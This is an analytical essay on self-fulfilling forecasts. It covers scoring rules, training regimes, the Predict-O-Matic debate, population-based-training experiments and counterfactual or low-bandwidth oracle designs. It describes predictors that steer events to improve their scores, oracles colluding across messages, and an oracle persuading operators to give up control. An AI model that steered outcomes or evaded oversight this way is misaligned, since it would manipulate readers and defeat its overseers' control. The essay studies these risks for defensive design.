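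Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point that lies between two others scores worse than at least one of them. The 46% forecast lies between two others, so it can never score best. Brier's rule and log loss treat the two outcomes alike, so under both, the fixed point furthest from 50% scores best.

Other strictly proper rules can favour a particular outcome. Suppose the deployer uses Brier's penalty but adds 0.1 to it whenever a bank fails. For a forecaster without influence, this rule is still strictly proper, because its forecasts don't affect whether the 0.1 is added. In the bank example, however, the expected penalty is now 0.053 for announcing 5% and 0.109 for announcing 99%, so the forecaster does better by announcing 5%. The rule saves the banks by rewarding the forecaster for keeping them open, which gives it a stake in the outcome that a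 pure predictor was not supposed to have.

### How large the error can be

Every proper scoring rule can be written as

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where G(p) is the expected score for honestly announcing p, and g(p) is the slope of G. For Brier's rule, G(p) = −p(1 − p) and g(p) = 2p − 1. Oesterheld and colleagues use this form to find the forecast that maximises S(p, f(p)). If that forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the functions are smooth, the derivative there must be zero. With two outcomes, this gives

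p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p)/g′(p).

The left side is the forecast's error. It is zero only if the response is flat at that point or g(p) is zero. The response is flat at the bank's two extreme fixed points, and under Brier's rule g(p) is zero at 50%. In the first petrol town no forecast satisfies the condition, because the penalty is a straight line in p and the best forecast is at the end of the range.

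For Brier's rule, the right side is f′(p)(p − ½). The best-scoring forecast is therefore more extreme than the true chance when f slopes up and less extreme when f slopes down. Suppose the chance of a traffic jam is 0.8 − 0.8p. The honest forecast is about 44%, but the best-scoring one is about 46%. Forecasting 46% keeps a few more drivers away and lowers the chance of a jam to 43%, which is slightly easier to predict.

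Oesterheld and colleagues also show that such errors are the normal case. If a smooth response function is drawn at random, so that no particular value or slope has a positive probability, there is zero probability that any forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and the best forecast. The invented bank is an exception because its response function is exactly flat at a fixed point, which a random one would almost never be.

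The maximum error depends on L, the steepest slope of f. For a single probability, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true chance by at most L/2 under Brier's rule and by at most about 0.22L under log loss. In the first petrol town, L is 0.5, so these limits are 25 and about 11 percentage points. The actual errors were 20 and 11 percentage points.

If L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the best forecast's distance from it is at most 1/(1 − L) times the limit on the error. When influence is weak, both this distance and the forecaster's effect on the event are small. With L = 0.05, the best forecast under Brier's rule is within 2.6 percentage points of the fixed point, and the forecaster moves the event's probability by less than 0.2 points.

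The second limit becomes useless as L approaches 1. Suppose f(p) = 0.04 + 0.9p, whose only fixed point is again 40%. The honest forecast of 40% leaves the true chance at 40%, with an expected penalty of 0.24. A forecast of 0% lowers the true chance to 4% and the expected penalty to 0.04. A small error, here four percentage points, therefore doesn't show that a forecaster has steered the outcome only a little.

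To estimate typical errors, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes under Brier's rule. They generated 1,000 random linear response functions and found the best forecast for the 948 on which the calculation finished in time. The average error, measured as the straight-line distance between the announced and true probabilities, was 0.100, and the average distance from the fixed point was 0.152. The theoretical limits on the error were much too high here, exceeding the actual error by 0.40 on average, whereas with two outcomes they had been exact for slopes up to 0.5.

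The simulation shows that large errors don't require a specially constructed response. But its forecasts had a lot of influence, with the five-outcome counterpart of L averaging about 0.56, and nobody knows how often a real published forecast has that much effect.

### Can a better scoring rule solve the problem?

Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for events with two outcomes, a designer who knows an upper limit on L can keep forecasts close to the true chance. For any tolerance above zero, there is a proper scoring rule under which every best forecast is within that tolerance. Their rule makes g grow exponentially, as in g(p) = e^(Kp). The ratio g/g′ is then 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K.

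With K = 50, the best forecast in the first petrol town is 42%, and the true chance is 41%. But the rule now penalizes overstating a true chance of 70% by one point about 500 million times as much as overstating a true chance of 30% by one point. Training a model on such a rule would do almost nothing to make its lower probabilities accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this imbalance, and that it grows exponentially as the tolerance shrinks or the permitted influence grows.

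Even this rule rewards some fixed points more than others. The expected score for an honest forecast rises with p, so the rule favours the highest fixed point, which in the bank example is the run. The mirror image of the rule would favour the lowest.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function with a given L. With two outcomes, the forecast is a single probability that can only go up or down, and a steep rule can penalize both changes. With three, the forecaster can also switch to a different list of probabilities that would earn the same expected score if it were honest. The proof uses a response function for which this switch also shifts the world towards outcomes that raise the score.

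This matters for language models, which choose among thousands of tokens. However, the proof establishes only a small unavoidable error, about 0.013L for weak influence, and gives no reason to think the worst case is common.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) tries adding audits, which penalise forecasters more the further their forecast is from the event's original probability. The paper considers two ways a forecast can influence an event. In the "drift" model, the event's probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. In the "reversion" model, an extreme forecast pulls the probability towards 50%, for example when a candidate seems certain to win and their supporters stay at home.

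In both models, Chan proves that under a strictly proper rule the original probability is the best forecast only if it is 0%, 50% or 100%. This holds however large the audit penalty is. A very small departure from the original probability raises the score in proportion to its size, but adds almost no penalty because the penalty curve is flat at its lowest point.

The first petrol town fits the drift model, with an original probability of 40%. Without an audit penalty, the best forecast under Brier's rule is 0%. It rises to 35% if the penalty is the square of the forecast's distance from 40%, and to 39.5% if the penalty is ten times as large.

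Chan therefore proposes dropping the accuracy score. The forecaster receives a fixed payment and faces only the audit, so it does best by reporting the original probability. He acknowledges that the auditor must already know something about that probability. It is also unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

Another problem with the target is that the original probability is also a fixed point in the drift model, but usually not in the reversion model. If a candidate originally has a 90% chance of winning, publishing 90% lowers the chance to about 64%. The audit would reward the 90% forecast even though it misleads everyone who reads it.

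Boeken and colleagues keep the accuracy requirement and remove the reward for predictability. If the deployer can observe several outcomes after the same forecast, it can estimate how unpredictable they are and subtract this from the penalty. For n events with an observed frequency of r, their score for a forecast p is

(p − r)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

On average, this equals the squared error alone, even when n is only 2. At the bank, all three accurate forecasts have an expected penalty of zero, so the forecaster no longer gains by starting a run, but it also gains nothing by preventing one. The method also needs repeated events, which an election or a war doesn't provide.

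### Forecasts for people choosing between options

A decision-maker might instead ask what would happen under each option and then choose. If the forecasts affect only the choice, they don't change what would happen under any given option, but the forecaster can still use them to steer the choice. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson describes this as a conflict of interest and proposes making several forecasters compete.

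In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, one option has a 50% chance of success and the other has a 25% chance. The decision-maker takes whichever option has the higher forecast. If the forecaster honestly reports these chances, the decision-maker takes the first option, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives the first option 20%, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19.

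The false number doesn't lower the forecaster's score, because nobody tries the first option and finds out that it was better. The forecast for the second option is accurate, so the forecaster's record looks perfect. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the decision-maker could respond in any way at all, ordinary scoring rules can also reward a false forecast for the option the decision-maker takes.

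### Are highly predictable worlds bad?

Some people fear that this incentive would lead a powerful system to bring about a terrible world, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* recounts a short story about a system that is supposed to maximise accuracy but nudges the world towards predictability.

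Under Brier's rule or log loss, if two forecasts are both accurate, the one that leaves the event less uncertain scores better on average. The less uncertain event isn't necessarily worse. Eradicating smallpox, for example, made the number of cases each year easy to predict. To conclude that these scores reward steering toward bad outcomes, one must also assume that the most predictable outcomes the forecaster can bring about are bad.

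A forecaster has an incentive to make something more predictable only if that would improve its score. A forecaster whose score depends on one bank gains nothing by making elections or the weather more predictable, and a bank run may make the rest of the economy less predictable. A system would have a reason to make the world in general more predictable only if its score covered a great many questions together, or one question whose answer depends on almost everything, such as the full text of next year's newspapers.

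A forecaster can also bring about only the outcomes that some forecast would produce. In the first petrol town, no announcement can push the chance of a shortage below 20% or above 70%, and none can cause deaths. A predictor that writes detailed reports has many more possible outputs than one that announces a single probability, and some of those outputs could do great damage if people carry out the plans they describe. Whether they could depends on the response function, which theorems about scoring rules do not determine.

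These premises are implausible for a forecaster with one small question and few readers, but more plausible for a very capable system that governments and companies consult about everything. Still, the bank example shows that the incentive can matter even when the harm isn't worldwide and the forecaster isn't very powerful.

A forecast of something terrible can lead people to cause it, even when none of them wants it to happen. Every depositor at the bank wants it to survive, but a depositor who reads that failure is 99% likely expects the others to withdraw their money and so does the same, and together they cause the failure.

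Reviewers who read forecasts before publication could do better, because they could withhold the 99% forecast. But they can reject only forecasts whose results look bad to them. Suppose a predictor can choose among many accurate forecasts about a new economic policy, and reviewers block those with visibly harmful results. Some of the remaining forecasts will lead to good results, and others to harms that reviewers overlooked or couldn't understand. The one with the most predictable outcome will score best, whether or not that outcome is harmful. So if the overlooked harms tend to come with greater predictability, the predictor will tend to choose a harmful forecast.

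Reviewers would also block some forecasts that they should publish. A forecaster who gives a bank a 99% chance of failing might be steering a sound bank into a run, or might be honestly reporting that the bank will fail whatever anyone says, and reviewers can't tell which from the number alone.

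## Whether a trained predictor would learn to steer

A predictor may never learn to make steering forecasts, even if they would score best, because scores change a model only through training. Training can favour steering only if it compares forecasts that had different effects. Whether it does depends on whether developers train the predictor on a fixed body of past data, retrain it repeatedly on data it has influenced, or reward it for the outcomes that follow its published forecasts.

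### What past data leave open

Steering can't improve a model's score on past data, because the outcomes are already recorded. Suppose a corpus covers 1,000 banks, of which 300 failed, and nobody published a forecast for any of them. A model that gives each bank a 30% chance of failure has an average Brier penalty of 0.21. A model that gives each bank a 95% chance causes no extra failures, and its average penalty is 0.63.

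Training therefore removes a habit of always announcing alarming numbers, but not a habit of announcing them only when readers can react. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a historical corpus contains no case in which the model's own forecast affected the outcome, so training doesn't reward the model for taking its influence into account. The corpus also contains no case in which the forecast should have had an effect and didn't, so training doesn't discourage this either. So the data don't determine what the model will do once people read its forecasts, which depends on how it generalises.

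Several models with identical records on past banks could give different forecasts for the first invented bank, which fails 95% of the time after any forecast of 25% or more and 20% of the time after a lower one. One model predicts what would happen if nobody published a forecast, and gives 30%. Another searches for any forecast that will be accurate once published, and gives 20% or 95%, whichever it finds first. A third maximises its expected score and gives 95%.

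Rubi and Johannes give a reason to expect honest reporting rather than score-maximising. Both policies have to estimate the probabilities, but the maximiser then has to calculate which announcement would score best. In training, the best-scoring announcement is always the estimate itself, so the extra calculation is wasted, and a preference for simple mechanisms would count against it. This is a reasonable argument against the third model, but it doesn't help choose between the first two, which both report an estimate and differ only in whether it accounts for how readers will respond. A model may even learn to account for this from its training corpus, which, as Hubinger and colleagues note, probably contains people reasoning about the effects of their own predictions.

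Past data also can't distinguish a model that gives its best estimate at the time from one that aims to be right in hindsight, because neither gets a chance to act between the forecast and the outcome. If developers later gave both models internet access, only the second would have a reason to make its old forecasts come true.

A commenter on Rubi and Johannes's essay objected that predictors would obviously be myopic by default, which would rule out much of this. One of them replied that myopia was more likely than not, but that nothing in training pushes towards it and nobody could guarantee or test for it. The essay also describes how a predictor might get around myopia by treating its own choice as evidence of what similar predictors choose, including its own past and future copies. It could then accept a slightly worse score on one question because that would suggest its copies were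 doing the same to make its question easier.

### Learning from outcomes the model has influenced

Suppose the developers deploy the model that forecasts 30% and retrain it on the results. After its forecast, 95% of such banks fail. The retrained model therefore forecasts 95%, and the banks keep failing at that rate. Retraining has produced the steering analyst's forecast, although no step compared the effects of different forecasts. If the first model had forecast 20%, retraining would have kept the forecast at 20%, even though 95% scores better.

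The petrol town shows more clearly what retraining leaves out. There, a forecast of p makes the chance of a shortage f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. When p rises slightly, the expected Brier penalty changes at the rate

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The first term measures the forecast's inaccuracy, and training that follows it moves the forecast towards the true chance. The second term reflects the forecast's effect on that chance. Ordinary training treats the recorded outcome y as fixed and computes the slope of (p − y)², which is 2(p − y). On average, this equals the first term alone. At the honest forecast of 40%, the first term is zero, so ordinary training stops there. The second term is 0.1, so a method that included it would keep lowering the forecast until it reached 0%.

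In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson study objectives of the first kind, called stop-gradient objectives because the calculation stops before it reaches the forecast's effect on the world. Oesterheld and colleagues show that fixed points are critical points of such an objective, meaning its slope is zero there. So a model can learn from successive live outcomes without any pressure to steer, provided each update treats the outcome as given.

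In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model samples a forecast, the developers publish it, and training makes forecasts with good scores more likely. Suppose the model forecasts 30% on some weekends and 50% on others in the petrol town. Its average penalty is 0.23 when it forecasts 30% and 0.25 when it forecasts 50%. Training will favour the 30% forecast, which scores better because of its influence on the outcome, even if nothing inside the model represents drivers or petrol.

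The table shows the forecast each method ends at if the model starts from the chance of the event when no forecast is published (40% in the petrol town and 30% at the bank) and if reinforcement learning tries enough different forecasts.

| Training | Petrol town | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed corpus | 40% | 30% |
| Repeated retraining | 40% | 95% |
| Live outcomes, each treated as fixed | 40% | 95% |
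| Live outcomes, reward for sampled forecasts | 0% | 95% |

In the bank example, the last three methods all give a forecast of 95%, so that forecast is no evidence that training has rewarded steering. In the petrol town example, only the last method gives a false forecast.

A predictor may not learn to steer even if steering is rewarded. A model that already announces 20% at the bank does much worse if it tries 30%, and does better than at 20% only if it tries more than about 61%. A learner that made only small changes would never reach those higher forecasts. But a language model writes its forecast as text, so it can easily produce "20%" in one sample and "90%" in the next.

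### The Predict-O-Matic debate

Much of the informal discussion of these questions goes back to "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a 2019 short story by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski about a machine that answers questions about the future. One of its engineers explains that the machine doesn't really separate its answer from the event it expects. Asking how likely the event is given the answer is then the same as asking how likely the event is given that it happens, a test any answer would pass.

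In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John Maxwell (2019) argues that such a machine would not make self-fulfilling forecasts by default. He calls current learning algorithms "dualist" because they treat data about themselves like any other data. The machine's model of the world might include a prediction machine, but it would have no special awareness that this machine was itself. It also couldn't take its answer into account while computing that answer, because the answer wouldn't exist yet.

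Maxwell illustrates this with a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued and will still be in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realises that the column would make investors sell, so the price would fall and the forecast would be wrong. The analyst drops the column and looks for one that would remain true after publication. Maxwell argues that a plain predictor has no reason to perform this extra check, so it would publish the original forecast and its readers would then make it false.

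A machine that tries to predict its own next prediction could also end up simulating a copy of itself that simulates another copy, and so on. Maxwell thought it would either run out of computing power or settle for a crude model of itself, and that neither outcome was necessarily dangerous.

Lukas Finnveden replied that this depends on the training. He agreed that a machine that learns from a fixed set of past cases would end up dualist. But if it predicts the real future and developers then adjust it according to what happens, he argued, training will select machines that allow for their own influence, because they predict better. Maxwell answered that this sounded more like reinforcement learning, which wasn't the design he had in mind. Finnveden responded that developers who forget that forecasts affect outcomes may think they are doing ordinary supervised training when what they are doing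 is closer to reinforcement learning.

Finnveden was less right about the result. He expected that an algorithm that tries random changes until something works would find fixed points. In the petrol town, such an algorithm would go past the fixed point at 40% and end at 0%, because it selects for the score and not for accuracy.

Evan Hubinger disputed the dualism itself. He argued that if a predictor's data contain enough about the predictor that it has to model itself, its parameters will hold the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes predictions and once in its representation of the world. Because training favours simple models, it should merge the two, and the model would then identify itself with the machine it represents. Maxwell objected that a compression program has no special advantage when it compresses its own source code. Hubinger replied that the simplicity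 of the model matters, not that of the data, and that a trained network has to learn how to make predictions and so already contains that information.

Hubinger seems right about the duplication, but his argument applies only to data on which modelling this particular predictor improves accuracy. A corpus collected before the predictor existed can contain such data only indirectly. Also, merging the two copies would give the model only a good estimate of what it was about to say. To steer, it would still have to use that estimate to choose among possible answers.

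Demski thought the line between searching for a fixed point and drifting into one was blurry. He imagined a person who often asks the machine what they are going to do and tends to follow its answer. This makes their behaviour a little more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and its next answers are easier to follow. Together they reach a self-fulfilling forecast without either searching for it. If the machine came to anticipate this process, it might give that forecast straight away.

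Vanessa Kosoy gave a mathematical version of this drift. A machine announces either A or B in each round. If it announces A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it announces B, B always happens. The machine assumes that A has a fixed chance of happening, unaffected by its announcements. It estimates this chance from past rounds and announces A with that probability. If its estimate is 50%, A happens in only 49.5% of rounds, so the estimate falls. Kosoy proves that the machine ends up announcing B almost all the time.

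So the machine settles on the more predictable outcome without any preference for predictability. But the proof describes the limit of infinitely many rounds, and the drift can be extremely slow. If the machine averages over all past rounds, the number of rounds must grow by a factor of about 10³⁰ to halve the share of A. If developers retrain it only on the latest large batch of rounds, halving the share takes 69 batches. Kosoy's example therefore matters mainly for systems that learn from recent data, or for announcements that differ much more in how reliably they come true.

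### Self-fulfilling forecasts without a self-model

Maxwell offered a prize for the first crisp enough explanation of how his dualist machine might go wrong, and gave it to a commenter called Bunthut. In Bunthut's example, the machine doesn't know that it is the metal box on the user's desk, but it believes that the box makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. The user asks how likely their digital records are to survive for 100 years. This depends on how hard the user works to protect them, which depends on the box's forecast. So the machine works out which answers would come true if given, and which of those would lead to the most paperclips. A low number would make the user rely on paper records, which need paperclips. The machine concludes that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling number, and it announces that number because the number will be accurate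 once given.

The machine has a belief about a box that is true because the machine holds it. No part of the machine has making paperclips as a goal. But the example does not explain where the belief comes from, and there is little reason to expect training on a fixed corpus to produce it.

A more ordinary belief could have a similar effect. In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell supposes that a predictor has learned only that the predictions of some forecasting system, which may be the predictor itself or a rival's product, always seem to come true. Suppose the predictor forecasts by drafting a story of the coming months and revising whatever looks implausible. If the trusted system's forecast turns out false in the draft, that looks implausible, so the predictor changes the forecast to match the outcome. But people in the story act on the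 forecast, so the predictor has to change the outcome too. It stops revising when the forecast and the outcome agree.

When a reader asked for the argument in steps, Maxwell conceded that this wasn't certain to happen, because each revision might improve one part of the story and spoil another. He still expected a good search for plausible stories to find consistent ones. He also described a second route, in which a predictor keeps a million drafts, each with a different forecast by the trusted system, and discards those in which the forecast proves false. The remaining forecasts are either self-fulfilling or would have been true anyway.

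The belief that a forecaster is never wrong favours the most predictable future, much as a reward for accuracy does. In the example of the invented bank, suppose half of the drafts have the trusted system announce failure, after which the bank fails 95% of the time, and half have it announce survival, after which the bank survives 80% of the time. If the predictor keeps only the drafts whose announcement proves correct, the share with a failure announcement rises from 50% to 54%. If one announcement covers twenty such banks and must be right about all of them, the share rises to 97%.

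If the trusted system belongs to a rival and really is that reliable, these are good predictions of what it will say. They become dangerous when the predictor's own readers treat its answer as the announcement. Maxwell adds that repeated use could have the same result. If operators keep asking one question while the predictor learns how people reacted to its last answer, its answers may eventually settle on a fixed point that nobody chose.

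### Experiments on hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether the training algorithm determines if a learner exploits its influence over its own data. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data that the system causes. The paper calls an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the learner wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training, and "revealed" if it would.

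In the simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other doesn't vary in the next round and is easy to predict. This adds about 0.25 to the squared error now but reduces the error later. Learners trained with ordinary gradient training passed the test because they kept predicting about zero.

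The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and an outer program periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. The loss stayed the same, but with large populations, learners now often sacrificed accuracy in the current round to make later rounds easier. The outer program never computed how a prediction affected the next round, but it compared learners whose performance reflected the effects of their own earlier predictions.

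A second test used a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that maximized only its current reward should always defect, and ordinary training produced this behavior. Population-based training again led many learners to cooperate, especially with large populations and frequent replacement. This could happen even when the outer program scored each learner on a single round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, which raises its current reward.

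This kind of correlation can mislead an algorithm even when there is no outer program. In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning, a standard method, learned to cooperate most of the time even though it was set to maximize only the current reward. The researchers had to choose particular starting conditions to get this result. Without those conditions, the algorithm always learned to defect.

They also tried rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited another. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, although with ten learners and the most frequent replacement it still appeared up to 20% of the time.

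The third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in that type, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The system was trained to predict clicks. Over 20 trials, population-based training made it accurate sooner than ordinary training did, and changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Among learners with less than about 60% accuracy, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training, so only fairly good predictors exploited the incentive. Rotating the learners didn't help in this experiment.

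The models were very small, and Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the simulated users to be influenced. The results depended on starting with a nearly even mix of users and on the mix changing faster than individual users' interests. The experiments do not measure how large the effect would be on a real site, but they show that a learner that ignores its influence under one training method can exploit it under another, even when the measure of success is the same.

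AI safety researchers have since applied the concept to language models. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) warns that the shift can deepen over several rounds of training on preferences that the model has altered. That can happen without any incentive to cause it, as when retraining turns a 30% forecast at the bank into a 95% one. To tell whether an incentive is involved, researchers would have to compare training methods on the same task, as Krueger and colleagues did.

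### Training forecasters on resolved questions

Some developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to forecast, using questions whose answers are already known. The model receives a question as it stood before the event, often with news articles from that time, and writes its reasoning and a probability. A program scores the probability against the outcome, and training makes the reasoning that led to good scores more likely.

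Although the model is trained by reinforcement learning, the outcomes are as fixed as those in a historical corpus. A model that reasoned "if I say 95%, depositors will panic" and answered accordingly would be wrong about most of the 1,000 past banks, so training would discourage that reasoning. But a model that can tell resolved questions from live ones could consider its influence only when answering live ones, and this would not show in its training scores.

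Resolved questions can still carry the influence of earlier forecasts. If a previous version of the model announced a 95% chance of failure for some of the banks, and they failed, the new model will learn from articles about those forecasts that the forecaster tends to be right. Maxwell's predictor without a self-model started from the same belief, though learning it this way doesn't reward the new model for steering.

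The larger risk arises when developers keep adding questions to the training data that the model has publicly forecast. Suppose it announces 0% for the petrol town and the weekend passes without a shortage. The developers can then train on this question in two ways, which differ only in which answer they score. If they ask the updated model the question again and score its new answer, they are retraining on data that the published forecast influenced, but the new answer can't affect the outcome. If they score the published answer and reward the reasoning behind it, they are rewarding the model for what its forecast brought about.

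Developers could also bring the incentive back by choosing between finished models. If a company runs several versions on live questions and keeps the most accurate, it does by hand what the outer program did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Chance would often hide the advantage of steering. In the petrol town, a version that always forecasts 0% has an expected penalty 0.04 lower than an honest one, but the company would need about 420 independent weekends from each version before that difference was twice its standard error. A company that scores thousands of live forecasts could collect that many, but they would be enough only if its forecasts influenced events as strongly as in this invented town.

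## Ways to remove or neutralise a forecast's influence

A predictor gets no reward for steering events if its deployer never scores it on an event that its own forecast has changed. Publishing nothing would achieve this, but then the forecasts would be useless. The proposed remedies try to keep them useful, but each blocks only some of the routes by which a forecast can affect its own score. A good test case is the first invented bank, which fails 30% of the time if nobody publishes a forecast, 95% of the time after a forecast of 25% or more, and 20% of the time after a lower one.

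### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

The best-known remedy is the counterfactual oracle. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) designs it under the pessimistic assumptions that the oracle is superintelligent and maximises its reward, and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to give up control of it. After each answer, a random draw decides what happens. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer. Occasionally an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the event, and scores the answer against it. Because nobody reads the answers that are scored, the oracle can't gain reward by influencing readers.

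Suppose the draw hides 1% of answers and the score is Brier's penalty. When nobody sees a forecast, the bank fails 30% of the time, so the expected penalty for answering p is

0.01 × [(p − 0.3)² + 0.21].

This is 0.0021 for an answer of 30%, 0.0022 for 20% and 0.0063 for 95%. The oracle does best by answering 30%, so the design removes its incentive to start a run. But the forecast still influences the outcome as much as before. In 99 cases out of 100 the operators publish the 30%, depositors panic, and the bank fails 95% of the time.

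Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the same gap with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published prediction of 6, and the only prediction that would have stayed accurate after publication was 10.5. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones.

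Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that such answers describe the wrong world, since anyone who reads one knows that somebody has read it. This is a serious problem for a depositor who wants to know whether the bank will fail, but it matters less to someone who wants a warning. An engineer who asks how likely a dam is to burst if nobody intervenes wants the counterfactual answer and hopes to prevent the burst. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about asking an oracle to identify future risks.

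### What hiding answers costs

Training is slow because the system gets feedback only from hidden answers. If 1% of answers are hidden, the operators need about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. They must also ensure that each hidden question gets a real result. As Armstrong and O'Rourke note, an oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if somebody tests the treatment after the draw has hidden its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers disappear only in the model the system uses for planning. No real answers have to be hidden, but the predictions then depend on how well the model represents a world without them.

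The operators must also accept that they sometimes get no answer. If they respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, depositors will read the second oracle's forecast. If that forecast is 30%, the bank will fail 95% of the time, and the first oracle's best answer would have been 95%. If operators always ask again, every oracle is predicting a bank whose depositors have read another oracle's forecast, and only the fixed points of 20% and 95% are stable. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. Rubi and Johannes think people would probably ask again anyway, perhaps in different words, because they would want answers to all their questions.

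Operators who follow the rules still can't control what other companies do. Rubi and Johannes imagine two firms whose counterfactual oracles both forecast the price of computer chips. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own answer but that people will read the other's, so again only fixed points are stable. This is less dangerous than an ordinary score-maximising oracle, because each oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer and so gains nothing by choosing the more predictable fixed point. This no longer holds if an oracle treats its own answer as evidence of what the other will announce.

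Hubinger and colleagues consider getting the same effect from a language model with a prompt that conditions it on a world in which people ignore its predictions. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that something strange has happened, such as a malign AI taking over. A better prompt would describe a world in which people had promised in advance to ignore the predictor if a random number generator gave a particular result, and it then gave that result.

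The rarer the draw, however, the more probability the model will assign to a malign AI having rigged it, just as a lucky random number can make a predictor assign more probability to being in a simulation. Hiding forecasts more often makes the condition less unusual and provides more feedback, but it also makes the oracle less useful.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, publishes every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that the operators consider harmless. This prevents long, persuasive messages. It wouldn't protect the bank from a run, because even a list of only "fail" and "survive" includes the answer that starts one. The design suits questions whose best answer doesn't depend on what is published. Operators can safely combine the answers of several such oracles only if they can check and reward each answer before they ask the next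 oracle. Otherwise, two oracles with 32 permitted messages each could work together to produce any of 1,024 combinations, none of which the operators have checked.

### Asking about the past or a world without AI

A forecast can't change the past, so developers could ask only about times before the predictor existed. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Developers could end the training data at some date and ask only about the period between then and the predictor's completion, but this leaves recent data unused and covers only a short period. Or they could train on all the data and ask about an altered past, such as a 2015 in which a fire had destroyed the world's chip factories. The predictor could then describe a long history without advanced AI. But its training data would contain evidence that no such fire happened, so it may treat the question as fiction or revert to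 real events.

Even with the first method, the predictor has one piece of information about the later world, its own existence. It might treat its creation as fixed and predict only histories that lead to it. The predicted world could then contain people reading its forecasts, which the developers wanted to avoid.

A preexisting forecast from a similar predictor can cause the same problem. Suppose the bank's fate is already settled, but a rival's model, trained in nearly the same way, had published a forecast of whether it would fail. Our predictor might treat its own answer as evidence of what the rival announced. Answering 95% would then suggest that the rival announced 95% and the bank failed, while answering 20% would suggest that the bank probably survived. The predictor's answer can't affect the bank, yet two answers again seem accurate, and one of them scores better. Hubinger and colleagues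 therefore think users will probably have to condition on worlds with no powerful AI.

Worlds without oracles are hard to specify and to learn about. Rubi and Johannes point out that people who lacked an oracle would have a reason to build one, so the predicted world might soon contain a new oracle that is asked the same question. If the prompt makes oracles impossible, the predicted world becomes very different from ours. A prediction of that world might include good research on AI safety but not a good policy for delaying dangerous AI. Developers also can't train a model on outcomes from a world that doesn't exist. It is also unclear which predictors to exclude, since people can create self-fulfilling forecasts without machines, as they do in asset bubbles.

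### Leaving the predictor no choice of answer

Rubi and Johannes suggest a less drastic change to the predicted world, which is to replace the predictor with a very simple oracle that gives fixed answers. In the petrol town, a forecast of p makes the chance of a shortage 0.2 + 0.5p. If the replacement always announces 50%, the chance is 45%, so the real predictor answers 45%. After drivers read this answer, the chance is 42.5%, so the answer is only slightly too high.

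In the bank example, the outcome depends on the replacement forecast. If the replacement is a 20% chance of failure, the predictor answers 20% and the bank probably survives. If it is 50%, the predictor answers 95% and the bank probably fails. Both answers are accurate once published, so whoever set the replacement determines which one the predictor gives, perhaps without realising it.

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range set by a rule, so that nobody makes that choice case by case. In its simplest form, the rule starts with the probability the event would have if the oracle declined to answer. It then adds the probabilities that would result if readers adopted any part of the range so far, fills in any gaps, and repeats these steps until the range stops changing.

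The rule starts at 30% for the bank. Announcing 30% would make the chance of failure 95%, so the range becomes 30% to 95%. Every number in that range alarms depositors. If they react to a range as they would to the numbers inside it, the chance of failure is 95% whichever part they believe, and the rule stops because the range already includes 95%.

The bank still suffers a run. Heitzig accepts this kind of result because people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by it, and the proposal is meant only to stop the system from choosing among accurate answers for its own reasons. The range can also be too wide to be informative. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely a startup is to succeed, and 10%, 80% and 90% would each be an accurate forecast. A version of the rule that must include every accurate forecast returns 10% to 90%. To compute any of these ranges, the oracle has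 to estimate how people would react to many answers it never gives, and those estimates can never be checked against what happens.

### Training a predictor to ignore its influence

Developers wouldn't need to alter the question if they could train a predictor to be consequence-blind. Rubi and Johannes think consequence-blindness would be ideal for safety, but they think it is unlikely to arise by default and know of no training method that would make it more likely.

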